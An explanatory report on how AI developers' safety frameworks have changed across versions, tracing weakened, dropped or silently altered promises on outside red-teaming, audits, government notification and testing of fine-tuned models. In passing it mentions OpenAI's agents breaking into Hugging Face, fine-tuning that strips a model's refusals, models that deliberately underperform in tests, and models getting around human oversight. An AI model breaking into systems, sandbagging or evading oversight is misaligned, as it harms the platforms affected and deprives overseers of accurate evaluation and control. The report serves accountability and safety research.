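# Dropped promises to notify governments, publish results or consult outside experts in AI developers' safety frameworks

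## Safety frameworks and the promises they make to outsiders

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy for testing its most capable models for catastrophic dangers, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and for responding when it finds one. Twelve developers have published such frameworks. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. Developers began publishing them voluntarily. California and the European Union now attach legal duties to these documents, but each company still writes its own.

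Much of a safety framework deals with a company's internal affairs, such as which tests it runs, how it guards its models against theft, and who signs off a release. In other passages, the company promises to tell a government about a danger, publish its test results, or let outside experts check its work. Outsiders have few other ways of knowing how a developer handles these risks, so the exact wording of these promises matters to them. Across successive versions, developers have weakened some of these promises, removed or moved others, and added new ones.

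### How a framework works

The core of a framework is a conditional commitment. The company names a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability) and promises to take some further step if a model reaches it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case, in which the developer tightens security, controls deployment and monitors use in real time if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

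OpenAI went through these steps publicly with its model Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas, including cybersecurity, and has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be that capable. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI then required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold and that it needed stronger safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, the framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model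 until its safeguards and security reach a matching standard.

Some frameworks are structured differently. The chipmaker NVIDIA gives each model a risk score from one to five, and a model with the top score needs approval from an independent committee. Magic, a small developer, tied its thresholds to scores on capability benchmarks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes Anthropic's original policy as a series of rising capability levels, with required safeguards for each and a commitment to pause if the company could not put the safeguards in place in time. Since version 3.0 (February 2026), Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. In the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". The plans and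 recommendations appear in separate columns of a table, so readers looking for promises have to check which column a statement is in.

### Where the frameworks came from

The promises to outsiders are older than the frameworks. In July 2023 seven companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, gave the White House a set of voluntary commitments. These included outside testing of models before release, information-sharing with governments, and public reports on what models can and cannot do. That October OpenAI published an account of its progress on them for the UK's AI Safety Summit, and in the same document described a Preparedness Framework in the making. (AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, has a summary.)

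Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. OpenAI published a framework labelled "Beta" on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024.

Days later, at the AI Seoul Summit, governments secured a broader pledge, which twenty companies have signed. The companies agreed to assess the risks of their models across the whole life cycle, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and say what they would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model. They also agreed to publish a framework, but eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

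The other twelve are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the public versions of all twelve frameworks. Seven developers published their first version within a fortnight in February 2025, around the next summit, in Paris. Five of the twelve (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) have never issued a second numbered or dated version, so only the other seven have revisions to compare.

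### Four kinds of promise

An outward-facing promise is a company's commitment to give outsiders information, access or a say in its decisions. Four kinds matter most.

- Informing governments. Anthropic undertakes in the current RSP that, once a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, it will identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and share recommendations for detecting and responding to them with policymakers.
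- Publishing results. Anthropic also undertakes to publish its Risk Reports, which are periodic assessments of the overall risk from its models, online and with some redactions.
- Testing fine-tuned and derivative models. Under version 2.2 of the RSP, six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements was a ground for a new comprehensive assessment of a model.
- Seeking outside review. In the 2023 Beta of its framework OpenAI wrote that it would "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models.

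Testing fine-tuned and derivative models matters to outsiders, even though the company can do it without telling anyone, because customers often use these versions. A fine-tuned model is one that a developer has trained further on extra data to change or improve what it does. A derivative model is any model made from another, whether by fine-tuning, by distillation (training a smaller model on the larger one's outputs) or by quantisation (storing the model at lower precision so that it costs less to run). If the developer tested only the original, customers using these versions are relying on results for a different model.

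These kinds of promises overlap. OpenAI's 2023 sentence covers both researchers and governments, and Zhu groups outside evaluation and government access under one heading, third-party involvement. Zhu therefore does not count changed promises separately for each of the four kinds.

### How to read the strength of a promise

Zhu compared successive versions promise by promise, partly by the strength of their verbs. "Must", "will" and "commit to" rank highest, followed by "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". A plain present-tense statement, such as "we publish our results", also ranks highest because in a policy document it describes a standing practice.

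An invented sentence makes the difference easier to see:

- We *will* give the government our biological-weapons test results before we release a model.
- We *aim to* give the government our biological-weapons test results before we release a model.
- We *may* give the government our biological-weapons test results before we release a model.

If the company releases a model without handing over the results, it has broken the first promise, and anyone who knows those two facts can tell. It has broken the second only if it did not try to hand them over, which an outsider would struggle to establish, and it cannot break the third.

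A framework can make promises of different strength on the same subject, so readers need to check when each one applies. Anthropic currently "aims" to have independent outsiders review its Risk Reports. For models that can fully automate or dramatically speed up AI research, it says the reports "will" be subject to review by at least one outside party.

Checking only whether "will" has become "may" would also miss most material changes. Zhu treats a change as material if it alters any of six things: the scope of the promise, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how binding the verb is, how much the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Changes of scope, actor and consequence account for most of the material changes in that collection. The invented sentence could keep its "will" and still commit the company to much less, for example if the company applied it only to flagship models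 or handed over a one-page summary instead of the results.

At least three developers changed commitments or definitions in their safety frameworks in 2025. In March, Meta deleted a few words from the statement of what its framework covers, limiting it to models that exceed the capabilities of existing frontier models. Previously, models that only matched those capabilities were also covered. Google DeepMind had defined a threshold for automated AI research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", but in September it changed the comparison to "historical rates" and removed the figure. In August, xAI replaced a commitment to have its safeguards tested by outside red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

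Developers also change what they promise to do when a model reaches a given risk level. Meta's rule for models at its "high" risk level was "Do not release" until April 2026, when it became "Deploy with mitigations". Meta also added a requirement for strong additional evidence that the mitigations withstand attack. Zhu codes the change as a weakening because, under Zhu's rules, a promise that is loosened in one respect and tightened in another counts as weakened. That rule is defensible, but it makes Zhu's count of weakened promises higher than it would be if mixed changes had a category of their own.

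When a promise contains a list, Zhu treats items introduced by "including" as part of what the promise covers, and so counts dropping one as a real loss. Zhu treats items introduced by "such as" as only examples.

Even the strongest verb guarantees little if the rest of the sentence is vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. One of their criticisms is that phrases like "as appropriate", attached to important decisions, make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its word. They acknowledge that the benchmark is demanding for such a young industry, but their point about wording holds regardless of the scores.

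Finally, a company can take a promise out of its framework but keep it in another document. Anthropic and OpenAI each now have a separate compliance document explaining how they meet their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published its own on 28 May under the title Frontier Governance Framework, which is also the name of Microsoft's safety framework. Anyone who finds a sentence missing from a new version of a framework has to check these compliance documents before concluding that the company dropped the promise.

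### Versions and dates

The dates below come from Zhu's list of versions, which runs to September 2026.

| Developer | Framework | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (19 Sep 2023); 2.0 (15 Oct 2024); 2.1 (31 Mar 2025); 2.2 (14 May 2025); 3.0 (24 Feb 2026); 3.1 (2 Apr 2026); 3.2 (29 Apr 2026); 3.3 (26 May 2026); 3.4 (8 Jul 2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta (18 Dec 2023); 2 (15 Apr 2025) |
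| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (17 May 2024); 2.0 (4 Feb 2025); 3.0 (22 Sep 2025); 3.1 (17 Apr 2026) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework; from version 2, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 1.1 (3 Feb 2025); 2 (7 Apr 2026) |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework; from December 2025, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | drafts (10 and 20 Feb 2025); 20 Aug 2025; 30 Dec 2025; 30 Jun 2026 |
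| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 1 (8 Feb 2025); Feb 2026 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | first version (17 Jun 2024); 2.0 (7 Jul 2026) |

The list remains accurate beyond September for two of the seven, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still gives version 3.4 as current. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun, but no version 3 was known by early December. The other five may have issued new versions since September.

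Version numbers do not capture every change. Zhu found nine files that a developer had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname or a repaired link. One exception was Meta's deletion in March 2025, after which the document was still labelled version 1.1.

### What a change of text can prove

Comparing versions of a safety framework shows what a company promised and when it dropped the promise, but not what the company did. A developer may go on briefing a government after deleting its promise to do so, or may leave the promise in its framework without ever having briefed the government.

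Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their safety frameworks, partly because most of the frameworks are recent, and partly because little information is public and no standard external audit exists. Earlier promises give some reason for caution, since a study described in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that AI companies had kept previous voluntary commitments inconsistently. The companies did best on marking AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

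A developer can also change its practice without changing its framework. In the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and early tests suggested how capable Astra might be, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended monitoring to training runs and evaluations it had not covered before. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, remained in force throughout, so comparing versions would not have revealed these changes.

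## Testing fine-tuned and derivative models: what the texts say

A developer can make two different promises about fine-tuned models, and commentators often confuse them. The first is worst-case testing, in which the developer trains a copy of its own model to be as good as possible at something dangerous, such as planning a cyberattack, and then tests that copy, which it does not intend to release. The second is coverage, which concerns models the developer intends to release or use. A rule on coverage determines whether the developer has to test again after making a smaller, cheaper or more specialised version of a model it has already tested.

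In December 2023, OpenAI promised to test models after fine-tuning them for dangerous tasks, and also to test the fine-tuned versions it sells. It rewrote both promises in April 2025. A company could keep one and break the other. It might train its flagship model to help with bioweapons and test the result thoroughly, but then sell a fine-tuned coding version without testing it. Or it might test every version it sells, but only in the form customers get.

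### Why a result may not carry over

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can remove these refusals while leaving the model's knowledge intact. A low score on questions about pathogens may therefore mean that a model knows little, or only that it refuses to answer.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave one reason for worst-case testing as the possibility that fine-tuning or tailored prompts may bring out more of a model's ability in a particular area of risk. Removing refusals exposes ability the model already has, but fine-tuning can also add skill, for example when a model is trained on hacking exercises. OpenAI's current framework treats these two effects differently.

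Small updates can also add up. Suppose a company must retest a model whenever its effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) doubles, and each monthly update raises it by 10%. After eight updates, effective compute will have grown by a factor of about 2.1 (1.1^8). The company will notice the doubling only if it compares each new version with the last one it tested, rather than the previous month's. Any rule applied to each update separately has this problem.

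### OpenAI's promise of worst-case testing

In the Beta framework, OpenAI committed to assessing each model as the "worst known case" for each type of risk. It would evaluate base models with well-designed prompts, and "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" with all safeguards removed. OpenAI used the word "will" for this commitment and made no exception for models whose weights it did not release.

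Version 2 has no equivalent sentence. In it, OpenAI writes that its evaluations "are intended to approximate the full capability" that an attacker could extract from a model. It uses the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and helps it work through long tasks), and a version of the model that rarely refuses. These measures should depend on how much access an attacker is likely to have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

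OpenAI thus narrowed the promise. It still commits to testing models without refusals, which may require a specially trained version, and it still mentions fine-tuning for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. For closed models, it no longer promises to train a version for a particular misuse. The "e.g." leaves room to do so in other cases, such as when customers can fine-tune a model through OpenAI's own service, but does not require it.

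A sensible argument for the narrower rule is that people who can only send prompts to a model cannot retrain it, so testing a retrained version would exaggerate the danger they pose. However, a thief who stole the weights could retrain the model. Under the Beta framework, a model's risk level without safeguards determined how well OpenAI had to protect it from theft. Version 2 also requires tighter security once a model reaches the High threshold. If OpenAI underestimates a closed model because it never trained the model for the misuse in question, it may also protect the weights too weakly.

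### OpenAI's rules on coverage

In the Beta framework, OpenAI promised to run evaluations as often as needed to catch "any non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. The framework had no separate rule for derivative models, so this promise covered a fine-tuned or distilled model if the change in its abilities was non-trivial.

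Version 2's section on testing scope applies the framework to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. A Safeguards Report is an internal document that sets out how a model could cause severe harm and how well OpenAI's protections work. Examples of covered deployments include all frontier models that OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially advance the frontier (even if only OpenAI's staff use them), and "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

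Footnote 6, attached to that last example, exempts models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantises from one it has found to be below the High threshold. These models "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

In the footnote, "safety measures" could mean only safeguards, but the phrase more naturally includes evaluations because the footnote is in a section about testing. The footnote covers only derivatives that OpenAI makes itself. A different example covers cases where OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model or releases its weights. Those changes call for a new assessment if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply.

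The exception for a significant increase is somewhat circular, because OpenAI needs a reason to suspect a gain before it runs the tests that would measure one. Ordinary benchmarks, which a company would normally run on a new model, may well provide that reason. But a model could improve at a narrow and dangerous task without improving much at anything else. In doubtful cases, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides whether the framework applies.

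| Subject | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing without refusals | Versions without mitigations | A version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals" | Restated |
| Fine-tuning for a particular misuse | Promised for evaluations generally | Mentioned for models whose weights OpenAI will release | Narrowed |
| When to test again | After any non-trivial change in capability, including a more than twofold rise in effective compute | When a deployment might plausibly reach a threshold and existing safeguards do not address the risk | Restated, without the number |
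| OpenAI's own derivative models | No separate rule | Ordinarily exempt if the original was below High | Exemption added |
| Letting customers fine-tune, or releasing weights | No separate rule | Grounds for a new assessment if the old reports no longer fit | Added |

Coverage therefore widened in some ways and narrowed in others. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary otherwise critical of the company, welcomed the wide scope, particularly the inclusion of internal agents. Much still depends on what counts as a frontier model. In the same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

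Footnote 6 has also exempted less as models have improved. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. A distilled version of Sol would not qualify for the exemption. It might still avoid a full assessment if Sol's Safeguards Report covered the same risks and nobody thought the distilled version could be Critical. Skipping the full assessment would be reasonable if Sol's protections worked equally well on the distilled version, but they might not if the extra training had weakened its refusals.

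### Steven Adler's criticism

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the change within a day. He wrote on X that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," objecting that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and had left this off its list of changes. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) also reports that Adler was "overall happy" to see the update, which he thought had probably taken a lot of work and which OpenAI was not strictly required to make.

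His complaint about the list is justified. The change log in version 2 has twelve entries, and the sixth concerns how OpenAI brings out a model's capabilities. OpenAI describes the change as providing "more detail" and says it will consider a range of techniques to approximate what a capable attacker could do. A reader would learn that the passage had changed, but not that OpenAI had removed a promise from it. OpenAI was more candid in the tenth entry, which begins "Deprioritize safety drills". Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), discusses the removal of persuasion from the framework at length but does not mention tests of fine-tuned models. OpenAI therefore made a silent change, meaning a material change that a developer's own account of a revision does not identify, whatever the reason for it.

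Adler's description of the change is too broad, because Version 2 still provides for fine-tuning when OpenAI releases a model's weights, and for testing a version that rarely refuses. His wording also doesn't distinguish between the two promises. A reader could easily take "safety tests of fine-tuned models" to mean tests of the fine-tuned models that customers use, but the clearest loss was in worst-case testing of closed models.

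OpenAI had answered a related complaint a few days earlier, when the Financial Times reported that the company was giving its testers less time and, according to The Decoder's summary, had run specialised misuse tests only on older, less capable models. OpenAI told the newspaper that there was no agreed recipe for approaches such as fine-tuning, and that it was confident in its methods and open about them in its reports. That is a fair point about method, but it does not explain the omission from the change log.

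The newspaper's account also suggests that the new text changed OpenAI's promise more than its practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* goes further and asserts that OpenAI had simply "ignored" the fine-tuning part of the Beta. The two accounts differ slightly, because the newspaper reported tests on older models. But on either account, OpenAI had stopped short of what it promised for its newest models before April 2025. Deleting the promise brought the framework closer to what the company was doing, and meant that outsiders could no longer hold the company to that promise.

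### The case for exempting derivatives

A quantised model is usually slightly less capable than the original, and a distilled one is often weaker too. If the original is far below a threshold, either kind of copy is unlikely to reach it, and the specialists who would spend a fortnight confirming this could test a more dangerous model instead.

OpenAI said in April 2025 that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". It responded with a larger set of automated tests, backed by occasional in-depth studies. Full worst-case testing of every minor version would be slow and expensive. But if a model can improve substantially without a major training run, an update that looks minor may not be, which is a reason not to rely on the size of a training run to decide when to test.

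How safe it is to exempt derivative models from testing depends largely on how the developer tested the original. If the developer trained the original for the misuse and it still fell well short of the threshold, that is good evidence that its derivatives would too. If the developer only removed the model's refusals, the test shows what the model could do at the time, but much less about what further training could add. Testing derivatives and testing for the worst case are separate promises, but exempting derivatives is riskier when the worst-case test is weak.

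OpenAI acknowledges half of this in version 2, where it calls any one-time test "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may turn out to do and commits to reassessing its evaluations as techniques improve. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the purpose of these tests is to find a ceiling. It proposes a safety buffer, in which the developer estimates how far improved techniques might raise the score, adds that to the result, and compares the total with the threshold. OpenAI does not mention a buffer in version 2. A buffer would make the exemption in footnote 6 much easier to defend, because a derivative would have to use up that margin before it became dangerous.

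### Fine-tuning rules at other developers

In the first version of its RSP, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also promised to evaluate them every three months to catch gradual gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic lengthened this interval to six months in version 2.0 and kept it at six in version 2.2.

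A calendar rule is crude, since six months of work might produce a large gain or almost none. But it requires tests whether or not anyone has noticed a gain, so it avoids the circularity in OpenAI's footnote. An outsider who knows the dates can also check whether the company has complied.

Anthropic dropped the six-month trigger in version 3.0, in February 2026. Its Risk Reports could partly replace the trigger if they cover the updated models and draw on new tests of them. But a promise to report on overall risk does not commit Anthropic to retesting a particular model after a fixed period.

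Google DeepMind began with a similar but more weakly worded rule. In version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, it was "aiming" to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 2.0, in February 2025, dropped both figures. The company kept the idea of early-warning tests, with alerts set to go off before a model reached a dangerous level, and said it might test more often if progress sped up. This is a reasonable way to run a testing programme, and it includes a safety margin that OpenAI's framework lacks, but without the figures outsiders can no longer tell when a test is late.

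Microsoft and Meta have addressed worst-case testing. In its February 2025 framework, Microsoft lists fine-tuning among the techniques its evaluations should include to improve the model's performance on the capability being tested. That comes close to OpenAI's old promise. Meta wrote in its 2025 framework that it prepares the version it tests to account for tools and scaffolding that an attacker might use. The omission of fine-tuning there is striking because Meta was then releasing model weights, and anyone who downloaded a model could fine-tune it.

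The essay *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* says only OpenAI has committed to testing versions trained for a specific task, which the essay calls the strongest approach. It finds limited evidence that OpenAI followed through. Microsoft's wording suggests that it may also have made such a commitment, but it states what evaluations should include, which is less binding than OpenAI's "will".

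A reader commented under the essay that no developer can test a model's true worst case at release, because other people will later make the model more capable by fine-tuning it and building better scaffolds. The reply largely conceded this but added that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and do not seem to test those either. The objection is a good reason to treat the worst case as an estimate, but not to skip testing a version that the developer already has.

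### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI did carry out worst-case testing in August 2025, before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. After the release, anyone could retrain the models and OpenAI could not recall them. Version 2 still mentioned fine-tuning for this situation.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers called their method malicious fine-tuning. They used further reinforcement learning to reward the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests until it largely stopped refusing. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to browse the web and gave it tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

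Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both areas. Gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

OpenAI's test was a serious attempt to find out what a well-resourced attacker could do, and it covered both effects of fine-tuning. OpenAI has better training methods and more expertise than most people who would misuse the model. But the researchers did not train the model for AI self-improvement, the third area in the framework. They also could not test it against techniques nobody had invented yet, which matters more than usual because the model will stay in circulation.

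METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods and asked what result would have counted as High. OpenAI first replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that includes test results, threat models and available safeguards. After METR followed up, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it registered them.

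Outsiders can therefore see how gpt-oss compared with other models, but not how close it came to the High threshold. The comparison with o3 does not show this either, because OpenAI had also not published the criteria it used to judge that o3 was below High.

### Closed models in 2026

Version 2 contains no comparable promise for the closed models that OpenAI has rated since. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, not Critical, in cybersecurity. The Beta would have required the company to train a version of that model for hacking and test that version too. Such a test is most informative for a model below a threshold, because extra training might push it over. It would not have changed the rating of Astra, which OpenAI has already placed in the top category.

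OpenAI appears to have its own specialised versions. When it tightened security after the Hugging Face incident, it reserved its strictest rules for work involving "Astra or cyber models". A model built for cybersecurity is much closer to the "fine-tuned versions" in the Beta framework than a general-purpose model, and OpenAI could test it without having to imagine what an attacker might build. Version 2 would cover such a model if OpenAI deployed it internally as an agent and it substantially advanced the frontier.

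OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies the company's risk assessments to "covered models" that it has released externally. It applies them to internal models only in some cases, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. A fine-tuned model on sale to customers could be covered. A copy that OpenAI trained only for testing would matter under these terms as evidence about a released model, but the scope clause does not require the company to make such a copy.

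OpenAI is due to revise its Preparedness Framework. Axios described most of the framework as dating from 2023, although it no longer includes the broad promise of misuse-specific fine-tuning. In announcing the revision, OpenAI said it would combine its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment, and that it intended to involve external organisations. It did not mention restoring the fine-tuned tests.

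## Outside review and audits: what the texts say

Companies use phrases such as "external review" and "third-party assessment" for at least four different activities.

- Testing the model. Outsiders find out how dangerous a model could be, for instance whether it can guide a novice through growing a pathogen.
- Testing the safeguards. Outsiders try to get past a model's refusals and filters, or past the security that protects it from theft.
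- Commenting on the reasoning. Outside experts read the company's evidence and say whether its conclusions follow.
- Auditing compliance. Outsiders check whether the company did what its own framework requires.

Outside reviewers and auditors need different kinds of access depending on their task. Those measuring a model's dangerous knowledge usually need a version that rarely refuses, while those testing the safeguards need the product customers will get. Experts commenting on the company's reasoning need the results, including any it won't publish. Auditors need dates, records of who approved what, and staff to interview.

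Anthropic reviewed its own first year under the RSP and, in October 2024, reported four shortfalls of the kind a compliance audit might find. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It had changed one of its autonomy tests without amending the policy, though on one reading it should have. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy called for. It judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk.

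Outsiders testing the model might have noticed the missing techniques, because their own scores could have been higher than Anthropic's, but they would not have learned that the evaluations were late. Anthropic carried out this review itself, so readers have to rely on its word that the list is complete.

### OpenAI's audits and outside access

In the Beta version of its framework, OpenAI listed three measures under the heading "Accountability": audits, external access and safety drills.

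The audits concerned the Scorecard, OpenAI's record of each model's risk level before and after safeguards. OpenAI promised that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit the evaluations behind it and the corresponding safeguards, by reproducing the findings or reviewing the methods. These audits would not have shown whether OpenAI was following the rest of its framework.

The Beta set no minimum frequency for audits and left the schedule to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, although it recommended a safety drill at least once a year. The board and staff would be able to see the audit records, but OpenAI did not promise to publish them.

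Two worked examples in the Beta suggest how OpenAI intended to use outside audits. In the first, a model reaches High risk for persuasion, and an outside audit confirms that safeguards have reduced the risk to Medium before OpenAI releases it. In the second, OpenAI forecasts that a model will become Critical in cybersecurity, and an outside audit confirms that the safeguards are sufficient before the model reaches that level. Both examples add a condition, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

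OpenAI promised to continue "external research and government access" so that outsiders could test its models in more depth. It attached no conditions but gave no details, so brief access for one university team and one government institute would arguably have kept the promise.

In section 5.2 of version 2, OpenAI has three clauses on outside involvement:

- It will work with third parties to evaluate a model's capabilities if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".
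- It will work with third parties to stress-test its safeguards if it decides that this is warranted and high-quality testing is available. It "may" seek such testing in particular for models above the High threshold.
- The Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to get independent expert opinion on the evidence it receives.

If OpenAI releases a High model and no outsider has tested the safeguards, it has still kept its word as long as it decided that outside testing was unnecessary. An outsider could disagree with that decision but could not show that OpenAI had broken a promise.

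The conditions have some merit. Few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risk, so a company that promises an audit in every case may end up hiring a poor auditor. The Beta's examples already allowed for that problem. Version 2 is also clearer about what outsiders would do, since it separates tests of the model from tests of its safeguards. But a condition about availability would have been enough to address the shortage of auditors, and OpenAI also made outside testing depend on its own view of whether a deployment warrants it.

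Version 2 changed both the strength of the promise and the kind of access promised. Researchers with access can choose their own questions, including ones the company would not think of or would rather not ask. Under version 2, OpenAI instead decides when to bring in evaluators. Section 5.2 does not mention government access, though a government institute could still be one of the "third parties".

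Zhu first coded the access promise as removed, then changed the code to weakened, reasoning that the clause about third-party evaluation is what remains of it. OpenAI's change log lists the lower priority for safety drills but does not mention the Beta's other two accountability measures, outside access and the Scorecard audits.

Such omissions are common. In revisions for which the developer published some account of the changes, Zhu found 17 material changes to promises about third parties. Readers could have identified seven of them from those accounts, which described another three only in general terms and left out the other seven. These are too few cases to show whether developers report changes to promises about third parties less fully than changes to other promises.

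Version 2 also contains new promises. In the Beta, OpenAI's own security team was to assess the protection of its most dangerous models. OpenAI now says that for models with High capability it will require third-party auditors to validate its security controls regularly, and will periodically publish a summary of the findings. The status of this promise is slightly unclear, because it appears in an appendix that OpenAI introduces as a set of illustrative examples, but the list of security measures itself begins "We will require". The list's wording is more specific and probably the better guide.

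OpenAI also committed to working with external experts on dangers it does not yet understand well enough to set thresholds for, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests. It announced this addition in the fifth item of the change log.

Neither version of OpenAI's framework provides for an outside audit of whether the company follows it. In version 2, employees can report suspected violations, and OpenAI investigates them itself.

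OpenAI's compliance document adds little on outside review. OpenAI says it takes feedback "where appropriate" from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments when it assesses which capabilities could cause severe harm. Version 2 has almost the same sentence, and the main addition is the European Commission. The passage covers advice on risks, so it gives outsiders no right to examine a model.

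Section 5.2 remains in force while OpenAI rewrites the framework. The company has gone beyond that section in practice, through a pilot with four outside organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the pilot in November 2026.

### xAI's external red teams

In February 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) promised that the company "will" have Grok's safeguards tested adversarially, "utilizing both internal and qualified external red teams". However, the draft applied only to models that xAI had not yet begun to develop, so the promise did not cover any version of Grok then in use.

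xAI published the finished version, its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), in August and dropped that limit. xAI writes that "we continually evaluate and improve robustness to adversarial attacks" that try to remove a model's safeguards, but does not say in that sentence who carries out the evaluation.

Stelling and colleagues, who work with the nonprofit SaferAI, found no commitment to external red-teaming left in xAI's August text. Zhu coded the same change as a weakening, not a removal. The findings are compatible because Stelling and colleagues looked for a promise to use outside testers, while Zhu traced the February promise and found that xAI had kept the commitment to testing but dropped the outside testers. The August text therefore doesn't require xAI to let outsiders attack its safeguards.

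In another sentence of the August text, xAI says that it "may also provide" external red teams or government agencies with unredacted versions of information it publishes. This offers them documents rather than access to test the model. It does not replace the February draft's promise of testing, because that draft already had a similar sentence next to the promise. Zhu treats it as a separate commitment about disclosure.

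xAI loosened another provision that matters to outside testers. Grok normally refuses requests connected with weapons of mass destruction, which makes it hard to measure what the model knows. In February, xAI wrote that it "will allow" Grok to answer such requests from some vetted users, and gave trusted third-party safety auditors as its example. In August, xAI wrote that it "may selectively allow" this, and added large enterprise customers to the example. An auditor who needs answers to dangerous questions now depends on permission that xAI has not promised to give.

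The August version is stronger than the draft on expert advice. xAI says it works with government bodies, private testing firms and academic researchers to find the steps at which a safeguard would do most to stop an attacker. It names the organisations that helped it choose which biological and chemical topics to block. It built a set of test questions with one of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and says it will deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than one in twenty of the restricted questions. This is a real contribution from outsiders, and it gives readers a specific figure to check.

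xAI also cites independent assessments which found that its models were less capable than human professionals at offensive hacking. It uses that result to justify relying on ordinary refusals to prevent cyberattacks. It promises to reassess the risk for future releases but does not say that outsiders will do so again.

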